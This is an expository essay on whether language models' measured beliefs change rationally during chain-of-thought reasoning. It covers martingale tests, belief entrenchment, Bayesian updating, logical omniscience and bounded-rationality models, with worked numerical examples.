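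A probe at the same two points can show whether the activations favoured 120 before the correction. If they did, the sentence may only express a change that had already happened. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes the two possibilities as different causal structures. Either the computation behind a step influences the answer, or earlier information mostly drives the answer and the model writes the step anyway.

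Resampling, as in *Thought Anchors*, can help separate them. Random sampling decides which sentence follows the prefix, so comparing runs where that sentence is the correction with runs where it isn't is like a randomised experiment. If both groups end at 120 equally often, the correction made no difference to the outcome, however much the forced answer changed. The researcher must sort the runs by that next sentence alone.

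The researcher can then change 6,000 to 5,500, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model uses the written product, it should answer 5,500 / 50 = 110. A switch to 210 would show only that the edit disrupted the reasoning. A return to 120 would be ambiguous, because the model might have noticed the error and redone the multiplication.

These tests can establish that the sentence affects the answer, but not that it does so through the belief the probe measured. To test that, a researcher would leave 6,000 in the text but replace the activations at that sentence with those from the 5,500 run, using the same patch at a random position as a control. If the effect runs through that belief, both the probe's later readings and the final answer should move towards 110. If only the answer moves, the probe did not measure whatever carried the effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's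 design comes closest to this, but it used small models and lookups of at most six steps, and it had no probe for the developing answer.

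## Do the measured beliefs change as probability theory requires?

If a reasoner can foresee that further thought will make it more confident in 120, it seems that it should already be more confident. More precisely, probability theory requires the expected value of a belief at the next step to equal its present value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

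### Why resampled answers always pass

Let M(t) be the probability that a chain ends at answer a, given the text so far, c_t. The model adds a sentence s with probability P(s | c_t), and the probability of ending at a becomes P(a | c_t, s). Averaging over all the sentences it might add gives

E[M(t+1) | c_t] = Σ P(s | c_t) P(a | c_t, s) = P(a | c_t) = M(t).

In the earlier resampling example, the model corrected its slip in 80% of runs. It ended at 120 in 95% of the runs with the correction and 40% of the runs without it. The weighted average is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84, which equals the probability of ending at 120 before the sentence.

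*BRIAR* (2026) states the same result for the probability that a chain will end in a correct answer. *TPPO* (2026) shows that each new token changes this probability by Bayes' rule, as if the token were evidence. For a sentence, the rule is

odds after = odds before × P(s | chain ends at a) / P(s | chain ends elsewhere).

Before the correction, the odds of 120 are 0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25. The correction appears in 76 of the 84 runs that end at 120 and in 4 of the other 16, so it is 3.62 times as likely in runs that end at 120. Multiplying the odds by 3.62 gives 19, or a probability of 0.95.

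The derivation holds however badly the model reasons. A model that filled its chain with irrelevant text and then picked an answer at random would still satisfy the property, so exact resampled probabilities can't show that a model is irrational. If measured shares seem to violate the property, the cause must be sampling noise, a change of settings or a non-random selection of chains.

The average probability of whichever answer a chain eventually gives will rise over the chain even if the beliefs are a perfect martingale. For example, among the 84 runs that end at 120, the average probability of 120 rises from 0.84 to 0.90 after the next sentence, because most of these runs made the correction. To avoid this selection effect, a fair test fixes the answer to track in advance and includes every chain.

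### A rise that an observer could predict

Forced answers have no such guarantee. The derivation needs a single event throughout, but each forced answer concerns a different event, such as what the model would say if stopped after step 2 or after step 3. Stated confidence in 120 concerns a single proposition, but a model can write any number at any point, so nothing ensures that the numbers are consistent with each other.

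Suppose a model gives the correct option a forced probability of 0.4 before it reasons. In 90% of full runs this probability ends at 1, and in the other 10% it ends at 0. The average final probability is 0.9, so anyone who knew these figures could have predicted an average rise of 0.5. The resampled probability would have been 0.9 from the start.

The probability a model gives the right answer can rise predictably without the model being biased. Someone about to do a long multiplication with four possible answers might give the right one a probability of 0.4, while being almost sure they will end up choosing correctly. They can't raise that probability in advance, because they have to do the multiplication to find out which answer is right. An observer who predicts the rise has either run the model many times or already knows the answer.

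The rise would suggest irrationality if something obvious predicted it. Suppose that, across many questions, when the leading option has a forced probability of 0.4, the chain ends on that option 90% of the time. The model could then replace 0.4 with 0.9 without solving anything. A test of rationality should therefore try to predict changes in belief from information that the reasoner can use with little computation, such as its current belief.

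A test of this must also compare estimates of the same quantity. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states before reasoning, which estimates whether it will solve the problem, from the confidence it states afterwards, which estimates whether one particular answer is correct. The two should agree only on average. If a model states 60% confidence beforehand and its confidence afterwards averages 85% over many answers to the same question, at least one of the figures is wrong.

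In *From Drift to Coherence*, researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write a long list of answers to a commonsense question and calculated the exact probabilities for each next answer. The average distribution shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model saw nothing new except its own answers, so a coherent reasoner's average distribution should not have shifted. But the prompt asked for a random sample from the model's beliefs, and the model may just be bad at starting such a list. Another model, OLMo-3-7B, was 57% accurate on the same benchmark when it wrote lists and 75% when it answered directly.

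A martingale also limits how much a belief can swing on average. *TRACE* (2026) proves that if the current probability of success is V, the squared changes from now until the outcome add up to V(1 − V) on average. In the invented five-step sum, the forced probability of 120 starts at 0.35, so the expected total is 0.23, but the slip and its correction bring the actual total to 0.47. A single chain can exceed the average by chance. If most chains did, the readings would be shifting and later reversing, as Qwen3-4B's forced answers seem to do on maths problems.

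### The Martingale Score

In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues test whether a present belief predicts the next change of belief. They take the probability b of a "yes" outcome at each step and fit a straight line to the changes:

Δb = β₀ + M·b + ε

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero for a martingale. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern called belief entrenchment.

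They applied the score to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The models forecast events, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite counterarguments to their views), and predicted whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. In each task, the models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some runs had no system prompt, some had a prompt to think critically, and some had a prompt to argue only for the model's existing belief.

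With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The averages were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions. These are effects per reasoning step, so on the opinion questions, a belief of 0.8 would change by about 0.05 more at each step than a belief of 0.3. This difference could add up over a long chain. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model, was the least entrenched. In forecasting, no debate score differed significantly from zero.

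The average for paper decisions seems to have been calculated without the scores' minus signs. With the signs included, the published scores average 0.057. All three negative scores came from the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment.

That odd result may come from how He and colleagues measured belief. They had GPT-4o, as an independent observer, read the written steps and estimate the probability of the "yes" outcome after each one, because they considered the models' own probabilities poorly calibrated. The score therefore describes how a reader's belief changes. A model's reasoning may support only its own view and contradict the reader's initial one, which would produce a negative slope.

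Other judges gave ratings similar to GPT-4o's. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.78 for three other language models and 0.72 and 0.88 for two people, although each person rated at most 20 problems. Readers therefore tend to agree about how convincing the text is, but this doesn't show that their ratings match what the model that wrote it believed.

GPT-4o also received all the steps in one list and rated every belief in a single reply. The prompt told it to consider only the steps up to each point, but it could see the later ones, which could have influenced its earlier readings. For example, if the true beliefs are 0.3 or 0.7 equally often, and each then moves up or down by 0.2 with equal probability, the true slope is zero. If GPT-4o's earlier readings are a tenth of the way towards the later ones, the measured slope becomes 0.09, as large as many of the reported scores. Random error in the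 earlier readings would lower the slope, because a belief that GPT-4o rated too high by chance tends to fall back.

### Entrenched, or too cautious at the start?

The slope would be ambiguous even if we could measure the model's beliefs perfectly. Suppose a reasoner starts each question at 0.6 or 0.4, leans toward the right answer 80% of the time, and always reaches the right answer after thinking. Beliefs that start at 0.6 end at 0.8 on average, and those that start at 0.4 end at 0.2. The Martingale Score is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, far higher than any that He and colleagues found, even though thinking always led to the right answer. The reasoner's only error was that its starting beliefs were underconfident.

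The score can also miss predictable changes. If every belief rose by 0.1 regardless of where it started, the intercept β₀ would account for the change and M would be zero.

Accuracy helps to distinguish harmful entrenchment from excessive initial caution. In forecasting, setups with larger absolute Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores. Forecasts were slightly better than always saying 50% when the Martingale Score was near zero, and worse than that when it was 0.04. If the positive slopes came mainly from cautious models finding the truth, we would expect larger scores to go with better forecasts.

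This is the best evidence that the score detects something harmful, but it is a correlation across combinations of model, prompt and method. He and colleagues controlled for these factors and wrote that they had demonstrated causality, but that claim is too strong because they did not vary entrenchment independently of everything else. They also acknowledge that the link did not appear for paper decisions. On average, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth.

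### Strong first answers

Wan and colleagues looked for confirmation bias by examining how a model's direct answer relates to the reasoning that follows. They averaged the log probabilities of each option's tokens, converted the averages into a distribution over the options, and treated low entropy as a sign of strong belief.

Most of the detailed results come from Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model was confident in its direct answer, it wrote shorter chains that gave more support to one option and fewer reasons against the others. These chains were also more likely to support the direct answer, according to a vote by four other models. In these cases, the model's final answer depended less on how relevant and explicit the reasoning was.

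The correlations may look stronger than they would for individual questions, because Wan and colleagues first averaged the data over groups of questions with similar entropy. One would also expect correlations in this direction from a model that has learned some of the answers, because it would be confident about those and unlikely to argue for the alternatives.

They also had models answer using each other's reasoning, on questions where one model's chain contained enough information to support an answer but the other model's direct answer was different. The table shows how often the second model followed the chain, grouped by the strength of its direct answer.

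| Questions and reader | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, OLMo2-7B reading Mistral-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B reading OLMo2-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| SocialIQA, OLMo2-7B reading Mistral-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| SocialIQA, Mistral-7B reading OLMo2-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

An unbiased reasoner would show the same pattern. Suppose the chain is evidence that favors its own answer by a factor of 4. A reader that assigns probability 0.9 to a different answer has odds of 9 to 1 for that answer. The chain lowers them to 2.25 to 1, so the reader should keep its answer. A reader that assigns 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.375 to 1, so it should switch. To establish bias, researchers would have to show that models resist the chain more than the reliability of their direct answers justifies.

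Sticking to an answer also differs from entrenchment as the Martingale Score measures it. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to its direct answer and ends on that answer in 90% of runs usually sticks to its answer, but its belief doesn't change on average.

Differences between the models suggest that high initial confidence can limit how much a model gains from reasoning. Mistral-7B was the most confident on almost every dataset, and chain-of-thought reasoning lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71% to 69%. OLMo2-7B was less confident, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. But the comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways.

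Wan and colleagues expected reasoning to help more when they gave the model the facts needed to answer a question, because the model would rely less on what it already believed. On StrategyQA, the benefit of reasoning more than doubled with the facts supplied for Mistral-7B, from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points, and for Llama3-8B, from 2.6 to 5.7. For OLMo2-7B, it fell from 3.5 to 2.6.

### What new evidence does to confidence

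Bayes' rule has more definite implications when a model receives new information. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested three of them: confirming evidence should raise a hypothesis's probability, disconfirming evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. They added different kinds of passages to questions and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o to answer and state their confidence. The table shows average confidence and accuracy, in percent, on SciQ, a set of science questions.

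| Added passage | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Supporting | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Conflicting | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Supporting, with some false sentences | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| From another question | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
| Right answer, reached by luck or a guess | 83.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |

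Supporting passages raised confidence, as they should. Conflicting passages lowered it significantly only for GPT-4o. Passages from other questions also lowered confidence. This looks like a clear violation of probability theory, but it might be reasonable if passages shown with a question are usually relevant, because a passage that doesn't support the answer would then be evidence against it. Adding false sentences to a supporting passage left both models about as confident as before.

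All of these comparisons are flawed because the three principles concern a fixed hypothesis, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged the models' confidence in whichever answer each model gave. On GSM8K's maths problems, conflicting passages raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-3.5 may have accepted the false reasoning and become confident in a new answer. Its confidence in its old answer could still have fallen as Bayes' rule requires. Asking for the probability of the same named answer in every condition would avoid this problem.

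### Twenty Questions

Another way to keep the hypothesis fixed is to track the probability of the true answer. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* does this in the game Twenty Questions, where a player identifies a hidden item by asking yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers recorded the log probability that the model gave to the hidden item. Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions. Finetuned models updated their beliefs coherently.

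In this test, a good player's reading for the hidden animal should rise. If 16 animals are equally likely and a question splits them evenly, the answer raises the hidden animal's probability from 1/16 to 1/8, a gain of one bit. This rise is compatible with the martingale property because the player doesn't know which animal is hidden. For the player, each animal's probability is equally likely to rise to 1/8 or fall to zero, so its expected value is still 1/16.

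*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) measured Qwen3's beliefs on games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, so that Qwen3's choice of questions couldn't affect the result. Qwen3's belief in the true answer rose more in games that DeepSeek won than in games it lost. The measured beliefs therefore reflect useful information in the transcript, but this doesn't show that they changed by the amount probability theory requires.

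Strict Bayesian updating may be impossible in this game. Under Bayes' rule, an animal that starts with zero probability can never gain any, but a model can't list every animal in advance. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore lets the model add new candidates that fit the clues so far, and describes this as a necessary departure from Bayes' rule. This problem matters in practice because *BED-LLM* (2025) found that models' initial beliefs were heavily concentrated on a few possibilities. If a model first thinks of the axolotl after the twelfth answer, the animal's probability jumps from zero partly because of that answer and partly because the model hadn't considered it before.

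### Learning and thinking

The axolotl example mixes two kinds of change that the tests above often fail to separate. He and colleagues describe entrenchment as a failure to respond to new evidence, but their models received none while reasoning step by step. When predicting whether a paper would be accepted, for example, the models had the abstract and reviews in the prompt from the start. A reasoner with unlimited computation would have drawn every conclusion from these at once and had no reason to change its mind later. We need a separate theory of how a reasoner with limited computation should change its mind without new evidence.

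The supporting passages for GSM8K show the same ambiguity. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 24% to 97%, but they explained how to solve the problems. A worked solution gives a perfect reasoner no new information about the answer, but GPT-4o apparently answered without working the problem out, so the passage supplied the missing computation.

*BayesBench* partly separates the two. It presents accumulating evidence either in a fresh prompt each time or in a running conversation that keeps the model's earlier replies. The evidence is the same, so any difference in belief comes from the conversation format or from the model's own text. A researcher could separate them further by measuring the belief just before new evidence arrives, immediately afterwards, and again after the model has reasoned. The change between the first two measurements would include what the model learned from the evidence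 and whatever it could compute at once, while the change between the last two would come from reasoning alone.

To test whether the second change is predictable, a researcher needs many chains from the same starting point, such as the repeated samples of reasoning that Smolin and Wilder drew for each case. If the average probability the model states after these chains differs from the one it states before reasoning, someone with enough samples could have predicted the drift in its belief. The researcher could then use other questions to fit a simple correction to the initial probabilities. Any drift that the correction removes comes from poor calibration at the start or the end. Drift that remains could reflect computation the model hadn't yet done, or a bias that the initial probability doesn't reveal.

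## How should belief change when a reasoner thinks but learns nothing new?

Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief, awkwardly implies that belief shouldn't change at all when a reasoner learns nothing new. Under this theory, a rational reasoner's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms and change only in response to evidence. The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a reasoner who is certain of some facts is also certain of everything that follows from them. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. An ideal Bayesian would be certain that the earlier sum comes to 120 before writing a word, so working it out could not change its belief.

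Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show how the standard theory leads to bad advice. In their example, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. It is clearly reasonable for him to look, but the standard theory treats him as already certain of the answer, so it implies that even the slight effort of looking would be wasted.

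Schwarz argues in *Logical omniscience* that the hardest cases don't involve missing information, so they can't be explained the way one might explain Watson's, by saying that he lacks a piece of information and the note supplies it. A weak chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two has all the information needed to see that the move is bad, but has not put it together. If a friend explained the mistake, the player would already know every fact in the explanation (the bishop can go there, that leaves only two replies).

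### Weaker standards

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the probability axioms only to the possibilities that a person hasn't yet ruled out. The usual argument for the axioms is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that loses whatever happens. For Hacking, "whatever happens" covers only what the person still regards as possible. Someone who hasn't divided 6000 by 50 can treat 110, 120 and 210 as open and give 120 a probability of 0.45, as long as the three probabilities add up to 1. After doing the division, they must give 120 a probability of 1. Hacking requires a reasoner to be coherent only about what it has worked out so far. He doesn't require it to work out anything in particular, and he doesn't say whether 0.45 was a better starting value than 0.20.

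Even this may require too much. Suppose a reasoner has noticed that each line of a long proof follows from the line before. To respect one of these entailments, it must give the conclusion at least as much probability as the premise. If it respects all of them at once, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and the last line must be at least as probable as the first, even if the reasoner has never noticed that connection. Elga and Rayo conclude that no rule for a single set of probabilities can enforce all the obvious entailments without also enforcing some that aren't obvious. Dropping the rules altogether would be no better, since a reasoner could then find "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny".

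The statistician I. J. Good accepted that probabilities can change through thought alone, and called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". In one of his examples, a computer analyses a chess position. The position already determines whether White can force a win, but the program has to revise its estimate as it analyses the board. Good required a reasoner to repair the contradictions it finds and to weigh the benefit of further thought against the effort. This standard is realistic but hard to test from a series of measurements of a reasoner's probabilities, because almost any change could come from an honest analysis.

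Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, set a more precise standard using an imaginary stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share, and the prices change from day to day as it thinks. Very roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. (Polynomial time means that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

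Suppose that shares in the leading answers keep selling for 40 cents although those answers are right 90% of the time. A trader who always buys the leader makes an average profit of 50 cents a share, so a logical inductor must eventually raise these prices. The trader profits from a predictable drift in price, which a martingale rules out.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the framework values shares in every world that is logically consistent with what has been proved so far. The prices of a sentence and its negation therefore add up to $1 even if neither has a proof. If shares paid out only when someone proved a sentence, their prices would instead estimate whether it is provable. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), a logical inductor can learn patterns in which statements are true long before it has the resources to check them. When the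 truth values look random, it learns to use frequencies. For a distant digit of π, it would assign each possible value a probability of about 0.1 until it can calculate the digit.

This criterion requires more of a reasoner than Hacking's or Good's, because the reasoner has to learn from its record. But it applies only in the long run. A trader may make any finite profit, so a logical inductor could misprice a million questions in a row. A finite set of chains of thought could therefore show that a language model is currently easy to exploit, but not that it fails the criterion.

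### Information that a limited reader can use

We can also measure how much a line of working adds for a reader with limited computation. In Claude Shannon's information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but real readers need the decrypted text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for the reader's computational limits.

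They start with a class V of predictors that the reader is able to use. Each predictor f takes an input x and gives a probability distribution over the possible values of y. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the average log loss of the best predictor in the class:

H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V.

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since a class may have no single best member.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information in X about Y is the reduction in uncertainty:

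I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The class V must allow predictors to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose a reader is given many three-option sums like the earlier one, with each option equally likely to be right. The reader can do only one arithmetic operation on each sum and has to guess if it needs more. The table shows the information about the right option, in bits.

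| Text the reader receives | Shannon information | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 1.58 | 0 |
| The question and 50 + 10 = 60 | 1.58 | 0 |
| The question and both lines, up to 60 × 100 = 6000 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The Shannon column never changes, because the question already determines both lines and the answer. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, under which computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. The second line makes the answer usable because it leaves only one operation to do. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that features researchers derive from a dataset create no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

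In this example, the first line alone doesn't help this reader, although the second line depends on it. A step can therefore be correct and necessary but add no usable information when it appears.

A single step can also lower the probability a reader gives to the true answer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual cases, which compares the log probability of the true answer with and without the input and can be negative. If a reader gives 120 a probability of 0.33 by blind guessing but only 0.10 after reading the text with the slip to 10,500, the text is worth log₂(0.10 / 0.33), or about −1.7 bits.

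Probes already fit this framework. A linear probe on one token and an attention probe over the whole prefix are different classes of predictor, so the answer can be usable by one and not the other. A more flexible class can only lower the true uncertainty, but Xu and colleagues warn that it can overfit when researchers estimate that uncertainty from limited data.

### Measuring the gain from each step

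Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, try to find faulty steps in a chain by measuring how much each one helps to predict the correct answer. They fine-tune a second model, the supervisor, to predict the answer Y directly from the reasoning so far. The gain from step j is the drop in the supervisor's average loss:

gain_j = E[log p(Y | X_j)] − E[log p(Y | X_{j−1})],

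where X_j is the chain up to step j. They assume that a correct step should raise this quantity, and that after a step the model cannot do, nothing further will be gained.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received two numbers below 100,000, x and y, and had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. It got these right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. The gain was correctly lowest at the addition, the main point of failure. A classifier that predicted whether the chain would end correctly could not identify the failing step, because its average probability was 0.24 at every step. Llama mostly failed when one number was large and the other small, so the prompt alone was enough to predict the outcome.

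Ton and colleagues present the gain as conditional mutual information, which is a Shannon quantity. But x and y already determine 3x + 2y, so the true mutual information between the answer and any later step, given the prompt, is zero. The gains they measured must therefore reflect information that their particular supervisor could use. This would explain why the doubling step had a smaller gain than the tripling step even though it was correct more often. The supervisor may have been able to double a number without help. Similarly, the addition step may have had a small gain partly because the supervisor could already add two given numbers.

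A low gain is therefore ambiguous for a single step. In a second experiment, Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 solve school maths problems with every multiplication done wrongly. The average gain was 0.026 for multiplications and about 1 for the other operations, which clearly identified the fault. But when they used the gain to classify individual steps, they wrongly flagged 62% of the correct ones. On competition problems whose steps people had labelled, the average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for wrong ones and −0.011 for neutral ones.

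### Paying to move away from a first guess

None of these accounts specifies how far a belief should move after a given amount of thought. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) proposes a model that does, in which an agent trades the usefulness of its choice against the computation needed to make it. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) gives the motivation, which is that a limited agent can't search forever for the best action because it loses out while it searches.

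The agent starts with a distribution p₀ over its options and moves to a distribution p. Option a has utility U(a). The model measures the cost of the move by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and the agent maximises

F(p) = Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a) / p₀(a)).

The logarithm here is the natural one, so the divergence is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The inverse temperature β sets how cheap it is to move. To find the best p, define

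p*(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(a) exp(βU(a)).

Solving this for p₀ and substituting it into F gives

F(p) = (1/β) [log Z − D(p‖p*)].

Since Z doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, p* is the best distribution. The agent multiplies its starting probability for each option by exp(βU(a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all options start equally likely, this is economists' logit choice rule, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes.

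Suppose the correct option starts at 0.2 and has utility 1, and every other option has utility 0.

| β | Probability of the correct option | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.61 |

For β = 2, exp(2) is 7.39, so the correct option gets 0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) = 0.65. The penalty in units of utility is 0.47 / 2 = 0.24, which leaves a net value of 0.41. Staying at the first guess has a net value of 0.20. Moving to certainty carries a penalty of 1.61 / 2 = 0.80, which also leaves about 0.20, so for this agent certainty is no better than not thinking.

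The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule. Thinking multiplies the odds of the correct option by exp(β), as evidence would, although the agent receives no new evidence. But the model describes only the final odds. The agent doesn't know in advance which option has utility 1, and the model doesn't explain how it finds out.

### What the model rules out

For any two options b and c, the model implies

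p(b) / p(c) = [p₀(b) / p₀(c)] × exp(β(U(b) − U(c))).

If both options are wrong and have equal utility, the last factor is 1, so their relative odds can't change. Suppose three such options start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 2, they must fall to 0.18, 0.13 and 0.04. Readings of 0.05, 0.28 and 0.02 would also leave the correct option at 0.65, but they would contradict the model because the relative odds of the wrong options would have changed.

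Reasoning by elimination would fail this test, because ruling out wrong options one at a time changes the odds between the remaining options and the eliminated ones. In the invented five-step sum, the odds of 210 against 110 rise from 1.6 before the reasoning to 17 after the slip. The probability of 120 falls from 0.35 to 0.10 at the same point, which would require a negative β.

A defender could reasonably say that 210 seems to have the higher utility after the slip, but testing the model requires utilities fixed beforehand. If each option can have its own utility at each step, setting βU(a) equal to log(p(a) / p₀(a)) makes the model fit any change in which no probability starts or ends at zero.

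The rise in the correct option is no test at all if β is free. One can always solve for it:

β = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 gives β = 1.39, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 gives 3.58. Some value of β fits any rise short of certainty, so the model makes a prediction only when β carries over from one case to another. If the same amount of thought gives β = 2 on comparable questions, a correct option that starts at 0.5 should reach 0.88. A researcher fitting the model to a language model's readings would have to estimate β on some questions and check the predictions on others.

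The divergence is also a poor measure of how much thinking took place. The final check in the five-step sum raises the probability of 120 in the forced answers only from 0.95 to 0.98, a divergence of about 0.01 nats, which would be the same whether the check took ten tokens or ten thousand. If an agent thought for an hour and ended with the distribution it started with, the divergence would be zero. The divergence depends on how much the distribution changes, so it can greatly understate the computation used.

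### When to stop thinking

Resource-rational analysis counts the computation itself as a cost. This approach, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out for human cognition in 2019, asks which way of thinking would make the best use of limited resources. Computer scientists had already studied a similar problem under the name of rational metareasoning. The value of a further computation is the expected gain in the quality of the decision, minus the cost:

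value = E[best expected utility afterwards] − best expected utility now − cost.

A logically omniscient reasoner would never gain anything from computing.

A reasoner can stop too early if it stops whenever the next step alone wouldn't raise its expected score. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and each step subtracts 0.05. The reasoner has added 10 to 50, its leading answer has a probability of 0.40, and it still has to multiply and divide. If it multiplies and then answers, the probability is still 0.40, so its expected score falls by 0.05. If it also divides, the probability rises to 0.95, so the two steps together raise its expected score by 0.95 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.45.

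The right rule therefore looks ahead. If b is the probability of the leading answer in the present state, the value of that state is

V = max{b, E[V of the next state] − c},

where c is the cost of the next step, and the reasoner stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. Working backwards, the state after the multiplication is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the state before it is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Both are better than answering at once. A final check that fixed half of the remaining errors would add only 0.025, so it isn't worthwhile at a cost of 0.05 but would be at 0.01.

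Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it only if the information might change the decision. A check that may move a belief from 0.95 to either 0.99 or 0.80 therefore has no value if only the choice of answer counts, since the reasoner would give the same answer in both cases. If the reasoner must also state its confidence and is graded by Brier score, the same check slightly improves its expected score. Whether it is wasteful to keep reasoning after settling on an answer depends on whether the extra reasoning could have changed the answer, how much compute it used and what was rewarded.

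Working out these values takes computation too, and deciding whether to work them out takes still more. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this regress and think that at some point an agent must choose without considering how much effort the choice takes. They also think that expected utility is a standard for judging a train of thought from outside, and that the thinker needn't apply it at each step.

### Belief relative to a question

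Elga and Rayo's own solution to logical omniscience is to drop the assumption that a reasoner has a single set of probabilities. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) illustrates why with Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she's the person in 23-H, but if someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't produce it. Saying simply that he does or doesn't believe that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden would wrongly predict one of these two responses.

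They describe such a person with an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation, such as hearing a name and having to give the apartment, with the information available in that situation. In the version for decisions, every row contains a coherent probability function, and the person should maximise expected utility according to the row that applies. Logical competence is then a property of the whole table. A competent reasoner must respect an obvious entailment when attending to the sentences involved, but need not have every obvious entailment available at once. This blocks the argument from chains of entailments, because the entailments in a chain can be in different rows.

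Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true, but the sentence is a contradiction. At first Watson thinks it might well be true. He then attends to its parts one after another. Each time, the logical connections among those parts become available, and he updates every row of his table on them by ordinary conditioning. By the end, the sentence has a probability of zero in every row, so he declines the bet. On this account, belief should change without new evidence as if each step of reasoning were a piece of evidence about logic. The account also fits resource-rational analysis, because Watson can treat choosing what to attend to next as a decision like any other.

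On this view, a model could have a belief of 0.45 that the answer is 120 when someone demands a final answer after "60 × 100 = 6000", and 0.99 when someone asks what 6000 divided by 50 is. Neither number would be a measurement error. But not every inconsistency justifies a separate row. Elga and Rayo require the situations to be fine enough to capture the agent's behaviour and coarse enough to describe it systematically, since a table with a row for every wording would explain nothing. In Wang and Zhu's test of Qwen3-32B, the three demands that opened an answer box gave similar results and could reasonably share a row. The request for a bare number did far worse and could have its own row if the difference recurs on other questions.

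Elga and Rayo suggest that we ascribe a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people normally associate with it, rather than whenever it appears in some row. They doubt that any simple rule can do better. They discuss a witness who confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist to draw a beardless man. The table predicts both kinds of behaviour but doesn't settle which expresses what the witness really believes. A single measurement of a language model fills in one cell of such a table.

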